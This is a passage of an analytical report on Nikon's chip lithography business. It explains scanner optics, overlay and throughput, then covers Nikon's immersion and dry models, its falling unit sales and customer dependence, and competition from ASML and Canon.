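# Nikon's lithography business: products, customers and market share in DUV scanners

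## How lithography scanners work and how Nikon counts its sales

Nikon Corporation is a Japanese optical company, best known for its cameras, that also builds lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers and the glass plates of flat-panel displays. ASML of the Netherlands, Nikon and Canon make nearly all the world's chip lithography scanners. Nikon once held the largest share of this market. ASML has since overtaken it and is the only maker of the most advanced scanners, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, as the Japanese magazine FACTA recounted in *凋落「ニコン」が縮小均衡路線／新製品で「オーク製作所」を狙い撃ち* (2026). Nikon competes in the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) range, which uses light of 193 and 248 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). The industry often counts machines that use 365 nm light as DUV too.

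Chipmakers judge a scanner mainly on how fine a line it prints, how accurately it places one layer on another and how many wafers it exposes in an hour.

### How a scanner prints a layer

A chip is a stack of patterned layers, and the factory makes each layer in much the same way. It deposits a thin film over the whole wafer, coats the film with resist (a light-sensitive resin), exposes the resist in the scanner, develops it and etches the film. Nikon's *ArF Immersion Scanner* (2024), a leaflet for the NSR-S636E scanner, also includes two measuring steps in this sequence, one before exposure and one after development.

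During exposure, ultraviolet light shines through a mask, also called a reticle, which carries the layer's pattern at four times its final size. A projection lens shrinks the image and focuses it on the resist. The largest area these scanners can print at a time, called the field, measures 26 by 33 mm, so a full pattern on the mask measures 104 by 132 mm. The light falls on the mask only in a narrow slit. The mask and wafer move past the slit together, the mask four times as fast as the wafer, until the slit has swept the whole pattern. Canon's *Technology and Challenges for Making Semiconductors and Displays Indispensable in Our Living* also describes this synchronized movement of the two stages that carry the mask and wafer. The scanner then moves the wafer to the next field and repeats the exposure until it has covered the wafer. A field may hold one large chip or many small ones.

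Some simpler machines, including Nikon's 365 nm models, are steppers, which expose the entire field at once while the mask and wafer stay still.

Light changes how easily the resist dissolves. The developer washes away the exposed parts (or, with some resists, the unexposed parts), and the remaining resist shields the film beneath during etching. The factory then strips off the resist and begins the next layer with a different mask. Nikon says a single chip requires tens of mask changes.

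### The limit of a single exposure

The finest line a scanner can print follows from a short formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

R = k1 · λ / NA

R is the resolution, which for a dense pattern of parallel lines means half the distance from one line to the next. A resolution of 38 nm therefore allows lines 38 nm wide, repeating every 76 nm. λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers. It equals n · sin θ, where θ is half the angle of the cone at the wafer and n is the refractive index of whatever is between the lens and the wafer. The factor k1 covers everything else in the process that affects resolution, including the resist and how the light strikes the mask. ASML's *Pushing k1 further* gives controlling how the light strikes the mask as one way to lower k1.

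Nikon specifies a wavelength of 193 nm, an NA of 1.35 and a resolution of 38 nm for the NSR-S636E. Rearranging the formula gives k1 = 38 × 1.35 / 193, or about 0.27. The physical limit for k1 is 0.25, according to ASML's *CD = k1 • λ / NA*.

That limit comes from diffraction. A mask with evenly spaced lines splits the light into separate beams, and finer lines send the beams out at wider angles. The lens has to collect at least two of them, because the image on the wafer is their interference pattern. When two beams pass through opposite edges of the lens, the pattern repeats every λ / (2 · NA), and half of that is 0.25 · λ / NA. For the NSR-S636E this is 35.7 nm, only about 2 nm below what the machine achieves.

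There is also little left to gain from a larger aperture. In air, n is 1, so NA cannot exceed 1. Nikon's dry 193 nm scanners reach 0.92, which corresponds to a half-angle of about 67 degrees. An immersion scanner fills the gap between the lens and the wafer with purified water, whose refractive index is 1.44 at this wavelength, so an NA of 1.35 needs a half-angle of about 70 degrees. The two angles are almost the same, so nearly all the gain comes from the water. All three immersion models in Nikon's *Lineup* have the same aperture and 38 nm resolution. Immersion scanners no longer differ in resolution, so makers have to compete on overlay, throughput and cost.

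### Several exposures, and why overlay matters more with each

Chipmakers get past the limit with multiple patterning. They split a layer's pattern among two or more masks, each sparse enough for the scanner to print, and expose them one after another on the same wafer. Nikon says in *Semiconductor Lithography Systems* that this technique allowed mass production of chips at the 20 nm generation and below.

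Suppose a layer needs lines 19 nm wide with gaps of 19 nm. The pattern repeats every 38 nm, half the smallest spacing that the NSR-S636E can print in one exposure. The factory puts every second line on one mask and the remaining lines on another. The lines from each mask repeat every 76 nm, which the scanner can print, and the factory narrows the printed lines in processing. The scanner prints the second set in the spaces between the lines of the first.

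In a single exposure, the mask fixes the gap between neighbouring lines. With two exposures, the gap depends on the overlay, which is the error in placing the second pattern over the first. Nikon specifies a maximum overlay of 2.1 nm for the NSR-S636E. A shift of that size would change 19 nm gaps to 16.9 nm on one side of each line and 21.1 nm on the other, an error of 11%. In a 38 nm gap, the same shift would be an error of under 6%.

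Further exposures make the gaps even smaller and add placements that can go wrong. If two exposures are each aligned independently to an earlier layer, the random error between them is about 1.4 times as large as the error of either one. For this reason, Nikon Precision, the company's lithography subsidiary for the United States and Europe, calls the misplacement of pattern edges the main challenge in advanced logic chips.

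Nikon has stated its overlay specifications as the average error plus three standard deviations, so the figure is close to the worst error on a wafer and well above the typical one. The figure also depends on whether the same scanner prints both layers, because every lens and stage has small distortions that largely cancel when it does. For the NSR-S625E, another immersion model, Nikon specifies 1.7 nm on a single machine and 2.5 nm between two machines. The second figure, called mix-and-match overlay (MMO), matters more to a factory that wants to send each wafer to whichever scanner is free.

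Nikon measures MMO between two scanners of the same model, so the specification doesn't directly show how well a Nikon scanner would line up with a layer printed on an ASML machine. A factory that uses both makes would need to know this. Wafers also bend and stretch during processing, and Nikon Precision counts those distortions as a major part of the overlay error on real products. Nikon therefore builds equipment that maps each wafer before exposure and sends corrections to the scanner.

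### Throughput

Nikon rates the NSR-S636E at 280 or more wafers an hour, with 96 fields on each. At 280 wafers an hour, each wafer takes just under 13 seconds and each field about 0.13 seconds, including the time spent changing wafers. In that time, the wafer stage has to get up to speed, carry the field past the slit, stop and set off again. Canon says the stages in its own scanners accelerate at more than 12 times the acceleration of gravity.

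A scanner's rating in wafers per hour means little without the number of fields on each wafer. Nikon's NSR-S215D, which uses 248 nm light, is rated at 330 wafers an hour for 200 mm wafers with 46 fields each, and 200 an hour for 300 mm wafers with 96 fields each. It processes fewer of the larger wafers per hour but exposes more fields per second on them, 5.3 compared with 4.2. These ratings come from tests under set conditions, and a factory's actual output depends on its resists, its chip sizes and how often the machine stops.

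Multiple patterning also reduces throughput. A layer that needs two exposures takes two passes through a scanner, so a machine rated at 280 wafers an hour can complete that layer on at most 140. A chipmaker that cannot use EUV therefore needs more immersion capacity to make the same number of fine-featured chips.

### Light sources, and who sells what

Makers have improved resolution mostly by moving to shorter wavelengths. ASML points out that each move is expensive because it requires new light sources, optical materials, resists and processes. The last and largest move was to EUV light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, about a fourteenth of that used in immersion scanners. Glass and air both absorb EUV light, so an EUV scanner works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. One EUV exposure can replace several immersion exposures.

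In the table below, the resolution is the finest that Nikon specifies for each type, and k1 follows from the formula above.

| Type | Wavelength | Nikon's resolution | Implied k1 | Typical use | Sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i-line (mercury lamp) | 365 nm | 280 nm | 0.48 | Coarse layers; power chips, sensors | ASML, Nikon, Canon |
| KrF (krypton fluoride laser) | 248 nm | 110 nm | 0.36 | Medium to coarse layers | ASML, Nikon, Canon |
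| Dry ArF (argon fluoride laser) | 193 nm, through air | 65 nm | 0.31 | Layers too fine for KrF | ASML, Nikon |
| ArF immersion | 193 nm, through water | 38 nm | 0.27 | Fine layers, in one or more exposures | ASML, Nikon |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | No machine | – | Finest layers of advanced chips | ASML |

ASML sells all five types, Nikon four and Canon two. Canon also offers nanoimprint machines, which press a patterned mask into the resist and need no projection lens.

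The older types still sell because few layers need the finest lines. A chipmaker may print an advanced processor's smallest features with EUV and the next smallest with immersion, but the wide wiring near the top of the chip needs only KrF or i-line. An immersion scanner costs many times as much as an i-line stepper, so chipmakers buy a mixture to avoid wasting money on coarse layers. Layers printed with immersion also vary in how demanding they are. Nikon Precision's *NSR-S625E* describes that model as a machine for "middle critical" layers, a step below the most demanding ones.

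Some factories don't need the finer types. Nikon Precision aims its newest i-line stepper at makers of power chips, communications chips and MEMS, which are tiny mechanical devices built on silicon. Demand from those customers doesn't necessarily rise and fall with spending on the most advanced chips.

### How to read Nikon's figures

Nikon's financial year ends on 31 March. FY2026/3 here means the year from 1 April 2025 to 31 March 2026, and its first half ended on 30 September 2025. Similarly, "Fiscal Year 2027" in Nikon's *Financial Results and Presentation Materials* covers April 2026 to March 2027. But the medium-term plan that Nikon announced in May 2026 is labelled "FY2026-2030", which apparently numbers years by when they begin.

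ASML and Canon report by calendar year; Canon (2026), for example, gives January to June as its first half. FY2026/3 therefore overlaps with nine months of their 2025 and three months of their 2026. This three-month offset can distort annual comparisons more than its length suggests, because Nikon's chip machine sales are uneven. Early in FY2026/3, Nikon said it planned many deliveries and installations for the second half. Nikon would count a strong January-to-March quarter in the fiscal year then ending, while its rivals would count those months in the year just starting.

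The same problem affects market share. In its results slides, Nikon (2026) gives the size of the market for calendar 2025 alongside its own sales for the year to March 2026. It calls the market figure "market scale" but doesn't define the term, so it is unclear whether the total includes EUV scanners or used machines. A share calculated from those two numbers is a rough estimate at best.

Nikon gives separate totals for new and refurbished chip machines, which are used machines it has overhauled for resale. Its breakdown by technology combines the two, as in Nikon's *Consolidated Financial and Business Data for the Year ended March 31, 2025* (2025). In any period with refurbished sales, readers generally cannot tell how many of the immersion or dry ArF machines were new. The category "i-line, etc." also includes small machines called Mini Step & Repeat Exposure Systems. Each of these counts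 as one unit, as an immersion scanner does, so the value of Nikon's sales can change greatly while the unit total stays steady.

Nikon states in the notes to its accounts that it recognises revenue from products it has to install when installation is complete, and from other products on delivery. A scanner that left the factory in February and was fully installed in April would therefore count towards the following financial year. Nikon appears to count unit sales the same way. It reported delays in installing some chip machines at the end of FY2026/3, and it sold fewer new machines than it had forecast three months earlier. News of an order or a first shipment may come well before Nikon records the sale.

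Nikon's results slides count chip and display machines separately but give revenue and operating profit only for the whole Precision Equipment Business. This segment includes both kinds of machine, their servicing, and some newer products, such as a machine for chip packaging. An improvement in its profit may therefore come from display machines or from maintenance of scanners sold years ago. Nikon's *Notice Regarding the Revision of the Consolidated Financial Forecast* (2026) lists higher-than-expected service revenue in this segment among the reasons for raising the half-year profit forecast. The segment excludes Nikon's income from components for EUV equipment, which the company reports in the Industry Business, called the Components Business until March 2026.

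## Immersion scanners and the dependence on Intel

Immersion scanners print the finest lines of any machine Nikon makes, but sales fell from 11 in FY2024/3 to three in FY2025/3 and none in FY2026/3. Nikon links the decline to a large American customer, which it doesn't name but which is probably Intel. An ageing product is not the obvious cause, because the decline came soon after Nikon launched its most productive scanner.

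### The three models

Nikon has made immersion scanners since 2006. Its three latest models differ mainly in overlay and output.

| Model | Intended layers | MMO between two machines | Wafers per hour (96 fields each) | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSR-S635E | Critical layers of logic chips, with multiple patterning | 2.1 nm | 275 | Before the other two |
| NSR-S625E | "Middle critical" layers | 2.5 nm | 280 | After the S635E |
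| NSR-S636E | Critical layers, including those of 3D devices | 2.1 nm | 280 | January 2024 |

The S635E figures come from Nikon Precision's *NSR-S635E*, and the S636E figures come from Nikon (2023), the press release announcing that scanner. For the S625E, Nikon Precision gives an MMO of 2.5 nm in its description but 2.1 nm in its specification table. The higher figure better fits a machine for less demanding layers. The S625E replaced the NSR-S622D, which chipmakers had used for nearly a decade, and exposes about 1.3 times as many wafers an hour.

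The S636E's rated speed is only 2% higher than the S635E's, yet Nikon says its overall output is 10–15% higher than "current generation" systems. Nikon Precision's *NSR-S636E* attributes the gain partly to "daily productivity optimization". If Nikon was comparing it with the S635E, most of the gain must come from losing less time during the day, which the wafers-per-hour rating doesn't measure. A buyer could confirm this only by running the machine in its own factory.

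It isn't clear whether Nikon still actively sells the S635E. The model appears in Nikon's global lineup, but Nikon Precision's *Immersion and Multiple Patterning* lists only the S625E and S636E as products and mentions the S635E in a history of earlier machines. The S636E does the same job at least as well, so Nikon has little reason to promote the older model.

Immersion makes it harder to raise the speed further. A nozzle holds the water under the lens while the wafer moves. If the wafer moves too fast, the water can leave droplets behind, which cause defects in the pattern. The S635E scans at 900 mm a second. Its software uses the layout of the fields and the scanner's settings to predict where defects are likely, then changes the scanning motion to reduce them.

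Comparing these machines with ASML's requires throughput ratings for the same number of fields and the same amount of light per field, and overlay figures that are either all for one machine or all for a pair. Even matched specifications may understate a machine's performance. Nikon Precision reports that the S635E achieved a mix-and-match overlay (MMO) below 1.8 nm in a test on three batches of wafers, compared with its specification of 2.1 nm.

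### Measuring every wafer before exposure

Before a scanner prints a new layer, it has to find out exactly where the previous layers are. It does this by measuring small alignment marks on the wafer. If the wafer has only shifted, turned or stretched evenly, six numbers describe the movement of every point (x, y) on it:

dx = Tx + Mx · x − Rx · y

dy = Ty + My · y + Ry · x

Here dx and dy are the sideways movements of the point. The two T terms are the shift, the two M terms are the stretch in each direction, and the two R terms are the rotation, including any skew between the axes. Each mark gives two measurements, so three marks that aren't in a line are enough to find all six numbers. Scanners measure more than three to average out errors, but they don't need a mark in every field.

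This works badly on a warped wafer. Each deposited film can pull on the silicon beneath it, and 3D devices, which stack many layers, put the wafer under more stress. When the scanner's stage holds a bowed wafer flat, the existing pattern moves sideways by different amounts in different places. These shifts can be large by overlay standards, since a stretch of one part in ten million moves the edge of a 300 mm wafer by 15 nm, about seven times the S636E's MMO.

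An uneven stretch is harder to correct than an even one. Suppose the pattern along one diameter has moved to the right by an amount proportional to the square of the distance from the centre, reaching 10 nm at both edges. Changing the scale doesn't help, because both edges have moved in the same direction. The best single shift is about 3.3 nm, which still leaves an error of 6.7 nm at each edge.

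Nikon's inline Alignment Station (iAS) is a measuring unit between the scanner and the machine that coats and develops the wafers. It measures every field on every wafer and sends the results to the scanner, which can then correct each field separately, a method called feed-forward. The usual alternative, feedback, measures finished wafers and adjusts later ones, so it can remove only errors that repeat from wafer to wafer. Feed-forward can also correct distortions unique to one wafer.

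Nikon says the station doesn't reduce throughput. Because it is a separate unit, it can measure one wafer while the scanner exposes another. To keep up, it needs to finish a wafer about every 13 seconds.

The station can correct only the distortions present when it measures the wafer. It can't correct for heating during exposure, for example, which the S636E limits with lens materials that absorb less heat. The measurements also have to remain valid after the wafer moves to the scanner's stage, and a badly bowed wafer may settle slightly differently there.

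Nikon also sells the station as a standalone machine, the Litho Booster, which can send corrections to other scanners in the factory. Nikon Precision calls it an "open platform" but doesn't say whether it works with other makers' scanners. If it does, Nikon could sell it to factories that don't plan to replace their ASML machines.

### From eleven machines to none

Nikon gives the following unit sales, which include refurbished machines:

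| Financial year | Immersion scanners | All chip lithography machines |
|---|---|---|
| FY2023/3 | 4 | 45 |
| FY2024/3 | 11 | 46 |
| FY2025/3 | 3 | 28 |
| FY2026/3 | 0 | 27 |
| FY2027/3 (forecast of May 2026) | 3 | 29 |

Nikon's chart gives no immersion figure for FY2026/3, but the other types add up to the full total of 27, which implies that Nikon sold none. The trade journalist Paul van Gerven (2026) also reports this in *Nikon aims to win back ArF litho business*. The total fell by only one machine from the year before, even though sales of the most advanced type fell to zero. FY2024/3 was an unusually good year, however, so the four immersion machines sold in FY2023/3 are a fairer baseline for measuring the decline.

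In August 2025, Nikon's *Consolidated Financial and Business Data for the First Quarter* (2025) still forecast three immersion machines for FY2026/3. Three months later, Nikon's *Q&A of Financial Results for the 2nd Quarter* (2025) confirmed that the company had postponed them to the following year. Nikon added that its outlook for that year included the postponed machines "as well as others under negotiation".

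In May 2026, Nikon forecast sales of three machines. If those are the same three, Nikon didn't expect to record a sale from any of the other negotiations by March 2027. Nikon sells so few of these machines that one customer's decision can double a year's sales or reduce them to zero.

### The American customer

Nikon's *Financial Results for the 2nd Quarter* (2025) mentions "business performance challenges at a major North American customer". In its medium-term plan of May 2026, Nikon (2026) said that orders remained insufficient because business at its "core US customer" had shrunk substantially, and named reliance on a specific customer as a weakness of the Precision Equipment Business. Nikon does not name the customer or give its share of sales in either presentation.

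The customer is probably Intel, though this is an inference. Few American companies buy immersion scanners in quantity. Micron does, but it makes memory chips, and memory makers have been increasing their investment. Intel makes advanced logic chips, which Nikon designed the S635E to produce, and it cut its spending plans in both 2024 and 2025.

The customer's troubles cost Nikon maintenance income as well as orders for new machines. Nikon says service revenue from its core semiconductor customer fell far short of projections during the four-year plan that ended in March 2026. Over the same period, the Precision Equipment Business earned 92 billion yen less operating profit than planned. Nikon attributes the shortfall to its failure to replace the customer's lost orders and to weaker sales of its largest display machines.

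By mid-2025 Nikon no longer expected a quick recovery in the United States. At its August results meeting, a questioner asked about cancelled orders and returned equipment among suppliers to American makers of advanced logic chips. According to Nikon's *Q&A of Financial Results for the 1st Quarter* (2025), these had not affected the company because it had assumed limited sales of chip lithography machines to the US since the start of the financial year.

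Nikon issued its forecast of three immersion scanner sales on the same day, so it was probably relying at least partly on buyers outside the United States. None of those sales went through that year either. Intel's cuts explain why Nikon lost its usual volume, but not fully why other chipmakers failed to make up for it.

There were some signs of improvement in 2026. Nikon (2026) reported that Precision Equipment revenue for FY2026/3 had beaten its February forecast, partly because of higher service revenue, but didn't say which customers were responsible. In September, Bits&Chips, the magazine that published van Gerven's article, reported that Intel had signalled that outside customers would use its planned 14A manufacturing process. More production at Intel would eventually require more lithography capacity, but 14A is advanced enough to rely on EUV for its finest layers, and Intel could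 buy any extra immersion scanners from ASML.

Nikon's plans depend more on finding other customers. Nikon's *Q&A of Financial Results for the Year Ended March 31, 2026* (2026) describes more specific requests from several major chipmakers, mainly for the S636E and a new dry scanner. Nikon's chief executive, Yasuhiro Ohmura, later told the newspaper Nikkei that "purchase orders are nearing", as van Gerven reports. This is encouraging, but Nikon was also negotiating immersion sales in November 2025, and six months later it still forecast only three machines.

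China is unlikely to offer a dependable alternative to Intel because a proposed US law, the MATCH Act, would ban all sales of immersion scanners to China. *Lithography War*, by the pseudonymous blogger @lithos_graphein (2026), reports that by 23 November 2026 the act was attached to the Senate's defence bill in a version that would also end servicing.

### The cost of changing supplier

Ohmura says Nikon can charge less than its competitor because it makes many parts itself. Van Gerven doubts that a lower price is enough. Chipmakers also consider throughput, reliability and overlay, and a Nikon scanner has to work alongside the ASML machines that most of them already own. One difficulty is aligning a new layer to one that an ASML machine printed.

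Suppose an ASML machine prints a point 1.5 nm to the left of its ideal position and a Nikon machine prints the same point 1.5 nm to the right. Each machine is quite accurate on its own, but the error between them is 3 nm. Nikon's MMO specification doesn't rule this out, because it covers only pairs of the same model.

A scanner can compensate for a difference that stays constant. Nikon Precision says the S635E's Dynamic Matching Adjustment function extends its ability to match the overlay of other machines. But the factory must still measure the difference and check that it doesn't drift. *佳能新光刻机，挑战ASML？* (王, 2026), a Chinese article on Canon's new 248 nm scanner, describes this extra checking as a possible obstacle for Canon. A factory that stays with ASML avoids much of it. The argument is even stronger for immersion scanners, because the layers they print have less room for error.

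Masks add a separate cost to switching scanner makers. Chipmakers alter the shapes on a mask to allow for how a particular scanner will print them. Another maker's scanner may produce slightly different line widths from the same mask, even with the same wavelength and aperture. The chipmaker would then have to adjust the scanner or order new masks.

Nikon Precision offers software called OPE Optimizer, which uses a customer's test patterns to adjust the illumination so that all the scanners in a group print alike. A Nikon scanner that could reproduce an ASML machine's results from existing masks would be considerably cheaper to adopt. It would still have to pass overlay checks, because lines can print perfectly but slightly out of position.

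A one-time discount may not persuade a cautious buyer, because poor matching could cause losses every year. A scanner that exposes 280 wafers an hour for 20 hours a day makes roughly two million wafer exposures a year. If poor matching spoiled one in a thousand, the factory would have to rework or scrap about 2,000 wafers a year.

Nikon could probably enter factories that use ASML scanners most easily through layers that tolerate larger errors, which it designed the S625E to handle. But it reports requests mainly for the S636E, its machine for the most critical layers. This suggests that at least some chipmakers think the matching problem is worth trying to solve, perhaps because a second supplier would give them more bargaining power with ASML.

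### The next immersion platform

Nikon is also developing a new immersion platform with a major chipmaker. In November 2025 it said the work was going well and presented the project as one of its steps to secure the future despite the North American customer's difficulties. That wording suggests the chipmaker is a different company, but Nikon hasn't named its partner.

Joint development could help with the switching problem. The partner can test the design on its own wafers, probably including some with layers patterned on ASML machines, and ask for changes before Nikon finalizes it. A scanner that already works in one large factory would also be easier to sell to the next. But tailoring a machine closely to one chipmaker could make Nikon dependent on a single customer again.

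Nikon plans to deliver a prototype in "FY28", which almost certainly means the year from April 2028 to March 2029. In two presentations in May 2026, Nikon forecast when its metal 3D printing segment would become profitable, giving the year as "FY27" in one and "FY2028/3" in the other. Its short labels therefore use the calendar year in which the financial year begins. Jiji Press' *Nikon to Focus Investment on Semiconductor Business* (2026) uses the same convention, with fiscal 2027 starting in April 2027.

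Sales would come later still, since the partner has to test the prototype and Nikon has to prepare for production. In February 2026, Nikon (2026) said it expected "next-generation lithography systems" to begin adding to earnings in fiscal 2027, 2028 and beyond. The new platform can hardly account for the early part of that contribution, because its prototype is due in 2028 at the earliest. Other new products, such as the company's machine for chip packaging, are more likely sources.

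Money is less of an obstacle than time. Ohmura told Jiji Press that chip lithography would take a large part of the 360 billion yen that Nikon plans to spend on growth by fiscal 2030. That sum appears to cover all three of Nikon's priorities, which also include cinema cameras and metal 3D printers. The medium-term plan allows up to 800 billion yen of spending over five years, with 90% for growth and more than half of that for the three priorities, or at least 360 billion yen.

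The plan doesn't mention the joint platform, although it runs until March 2031, two years after the latest date for the prototype. In chip lithography, it focuses on selling existing models to several major chipmakers. For most of that period, Nikon will have to win immersion customers with the S636E and S625E.

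## Dry ArF, KrF and i-line machines, and market share against ASML and Canon

Nikon sold 27 chip machines in FY2026/3, all of them dry, meaning that they expose wafers through air. Twenty were in the i-line category, which prints the coarsest features, and only three were dry ArF scanners, the finest dry type. Nikon wants to change that mix, and said in May 2026 that higher sales of its dry ArF and immersion scanners would be the main driver of earnings growth in the short to medium term (Nikon, 2026).

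### The current machines

Nikon lists six dry models. The throughput figures below are for 300 mm wafers with 96 fields, except the SF155's, which is for 76.

| Model | Type | Resolution | NA | Overlay | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSR-S333F | Dry ArF | 65 nm | 0.92 | 4 nm (MMO) | 300 |
| NSR-S322F | Dry ArF | 65 nm | 0.92 | 5 nm (MMO) | 230, or 250 with an option |
| NSR-S220D | KrF | 110 nm | 0.82 | 6 nm (MMO) | 230 |
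| NSR-S215D | KrF | 110 nm | 0.82 | 15 nm (MMO) | 200 with options |
| NSR-SF155 | i-line | 280 nm | 0.62 | 25 nm (one machine) | 200 |
| NSR-2205iL1 | i-line | 350 nm | 0.45 | 70 nm (one machine) | – |

Advanced factories use dry ArF and KrF scanners alongside immersion scanners. When the industry was moving to the 20 nm generation, Nikon's *Release of NSR-S320F, ArF Scanner with the Streamlign Platform* explained that immersion scanners exposed the most critical layer, while dry ArF or KrF scanners normally exposed the remaining layers, critical and non-critical.

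The two KrF models print equally fine lines but suit different factories. The S220D's overlay of 6 nm is about 5% of its finest line width, which is accurate enough for many layers in a modern memory or logic chip. The S215D has an overlay of 15 nm, about 14% of its finest line width, and also accepts the 200 mm wafers that older factories use.

The 2205iL1 reduces the mask's pattern by a factor of five instead of four, so it can't use masks made for the other models. A factory that already has 5:1 masks for an old product can keep using them if it replaces a worn-out stepper with this machine, whereas switching to a 4:1 machine would mean remaking them all. The drawback is a smaller field of 22 by 22 mm, slightly more than half the area of the standard one.

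### The NSR-S333F

The S333F is Nikon's first new dry ArF model in more than a decade. Its predecessor, the S322F, went on sale in December 2014, according to Nikon (2014). Nikon's *Introducing the NSR-S333F ArF Scanner* (2025) announced that orders would open in October 2025 and deliveries would begin in the second half of 2026. Nikon (2026) reported in its annual results that it had shipped the first unit by 8 May 2026, ahead of schedule.

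The S333F combines an improved version of the S322F's optics with the platform of the S636E immersion scanner, including its faster stages. The resolution is unchanged from the S322F because the wavelength and aperture are the same. Overlay improves from 5 to 4 nm. At 300 wafers an hour, the S333F exposes eight fields a second, compared with about six for the S322F. It is also 7% faster than the S636E, probably because it doesn't have to keep water under the lens.

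Nikon says overall productivity rises by a factor of about 1.5. The higher rated speed accounts for a factor of 1.3, or 1.2 if the older machine has its speed option. The rest must come from fewer interruptions, which Nikon describes as better operational stability.

Nikon Precision's *NSR-S333F* describes how the platform saves time and limits errors. The scanner measures the position of the wafer stage directly. It maps the wafer in a single pass, using a focus sensor that works along a straight line, so measurements before exposure take less time. Technicians can also build and service the machine one module at a time, which shortens installation and repairs.

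Nikon Precision recommends the S333F for logic chips, image sensors and two kinds of memory, DRAM and SRAM, and says its overlay is good enough for multiple patterning. Two exposures could in principle produce 38 nm lines, which an immersion scanner prints in one exposure. A 4 nm overlay error would then change a gap by 11%, the same proportion as in the earlier example of 19 nm lines from the S636E, which partly supports Nikon's claim. But the two passes would cut output to 150 wafers an hour at most, so a factory would have little reason to do this unless it couldn't buy enough immersion scanners, in which case it might.

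### Unit sales and refurbished machines

In this table of unit sales from Nikon, the last two columns cover all chip machines, including immersion scanners.

| Financial year | i-line, etc. | KrF | Dry ArF | All new | All refurbished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2023/3 | 27 | 6 | 8 | 27 | 18 |
| FY2024/3 | 23 | 4 | 8 | 31 | 15 |
| FY2025/3 | 18 | 2 | 5 | 18 | 10 |
| FY2026/3 | 20 | 4 | 3 | 22 | 5 |
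| FY2027/3 (forecast of May 2026) | 17 | 2 | 7 | 23 | 6 |

Dry ArF sales fell by more than half in two years. An ageing product is a plausible cause here, unlike in immersion. The S322F was almost 11 years old when Nikon announced its successor, and buyers had good reason to wait for the new model after September 2025. But the decline began earlier, and the American customer whose immersion orders dwindled would probably also have bought dry scanners for its less critical layers.

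Nikon expects to sell seven dry ArF machines in FY2027/3, but its recent forecasts have been too high. In its *Consolidated Financial and Business Data for the First Quarter ended June 30* (2025), Nikon forecast sales of 34 chip machines in FY2026/3: 24 i-line, three KrF, four dry ArF and three immersion. It sold 27, and KrF was the only type to beat the forecast. The early shipment of the S333F makes the new forecast more believable, but one shipment is weak evidence that Nikon will sell seven.

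Refurbished machines made up 40% of Nikon's chip machine sales in FY2023/3 and 19% in FY2026/3. They suit factories that make older chips, because an overhauled machine can match the ones already installed, so the factory doesn't have to qualify a new model. Nikon needs used machines to overhaul, so the decline could reflect a shortage of them, weaker demand for refurbished machines, or both.

Nikon's sales of new i-line machines rose from at most 14 in FY2025/3 to at least 15 in FY2026/3. It sold 18 i-line machines in FY2025/3, but at least four were refurbished, because all four chip machines it sold in April to June 2024 were refurbished machines in the i-line category. In FY2026/3 it sold 20 i-line machines and only five refurbished machines of any type. Some of the new machines may have been the small Mini Step & Repeat systems, which Nikon counts in the same category.

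### The buyers

Nikon's results presentations don't name the buyers of its dry machines. The S333F is one of two models that "multiple major semiconductor makers" have been asking about, but Nikon hasn't said who received the first unit. The i-line steppers go to different kinds of customers, such as makers of power chips and sensors.

Chinese makers of older-generation chips are likely to be among the buyers, because dry machines print most of the layers in those chips. Nikon's accounts don't show how much these chipmakers buy. China provided about 170 billion yen of revenue in FY2026/3, a quarter of the company's total, but that figure includes cameras and display machines. 王 warns that swings in the Chinese market easily affect demand for equipment to make older-generation chips. This would apply to Nikon's dry machines as well as Canon's.

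Nikon also needs government authorization to export any of its lithography machines, even the 350 nm stepper. If new US rules stopped sales of immersion scanners to China but spared dry ones, the S333F would be the highest-resolution machine Nikon could still sell there.

### Canon's new scanners and ASML's NXT:870B

Canon announced two scanners in November 2026, one in each of the types where Nikon's dry machines are most advanced. One, the FPA-6400ES6a, is a KrF scanner that Canon planned to launch in early December. It exposes 400 wafers an hour at 96 fields per wafer, with an overlay of 4.0 nm, according to *佳能发售KrF半导体光刻机“FPA-6400ES6a” 实现高生产率和业界高水平套刻精度* (辛, 2026). ASML's NXT:870B, which began shipping in 2025, also exposes 400 wafers an hour.

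Nikon's best KrF scanner, the S220D, processes 230 wafers an hour. A memory factory that needed two million KrF exposures a month and ran each scanner for 500 hours would need 10 of the Canon or ASML machines but 18 of Nikon's, plus the extra floor space and staff. Nikon was already behind before Canon's announcement, since Canon (2022) offered upgrades that brought its previous KrF scanner, a 2012 model, to 300 wafers an hour and an overlay of 4 nm.

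Canon's new machine can also handle wafers that bow by up to 700 micrometres. It measures the bow before exposure and adjusts the suction on the stage to pull the wafer flatter. Nikon's alignment stations deal with the sideways distortion that remains in the pattern after flattening. Both capabilities matter for 3D memory. 王 names Kioxia, SK hynix and Micron as memory makers whose investment is lifting demand for KrF scanners. But Nikon expected its KrF sales to fall from four to two in FY2027/3, so it is missing most of this growth.

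The second Canon machine, the FPA-6300AS6, is a more direct threat to Nikon's plans. Until now, ASML has been Nikon's main competitor in dry ArF. Canon was due to start taking orders for the machine in early December 2026, 24 years after its last dry ArF model, according to 日本時事新聞's *キヤノン、ArFドライ露光装置を24年ぶり投入 12月上旬に受注開始* (2026). The FPA-6300AS6 matches the S333F's resolution of 65 nm and overlay of 4 nm, and its maximum NA of 0.93 is slightly higher.

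Canon built its dry ArF machine by putting a new lens on the platform of its 2012 KrF scanner. Nikon used its existing type of ArF lens on a recent immersion platform. Canon is aiming at memory, power chips and sensors, and its machine accepts either 200 or 300 mm wafers, including unusually thin or thick ones. Nikon's advantage is that it opened orders 14 months earlier and has never left the dry ArF market. But Canon has many more customers to sell to. It expected to sell 221 KrF and i-line machines in 2026, and a factory that already uses them could now add dry ArF without bringing in another supplier.

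### Why good specifications don't settle an order

Canon hasn't said whether the 4.0 nm overlay of its new KrF scanner applies to one machine or to a pair. An older ASML KrF scanner, the XT:1060K, achieves 3.5 nm on a single machine, according to an analysis that 王 cites, so ASML is ahead if Canon's figure is also for one machine. If it is for two, Canon's scanner may be better. Nikon's 4 nm for the S333F is a two-machine figure.

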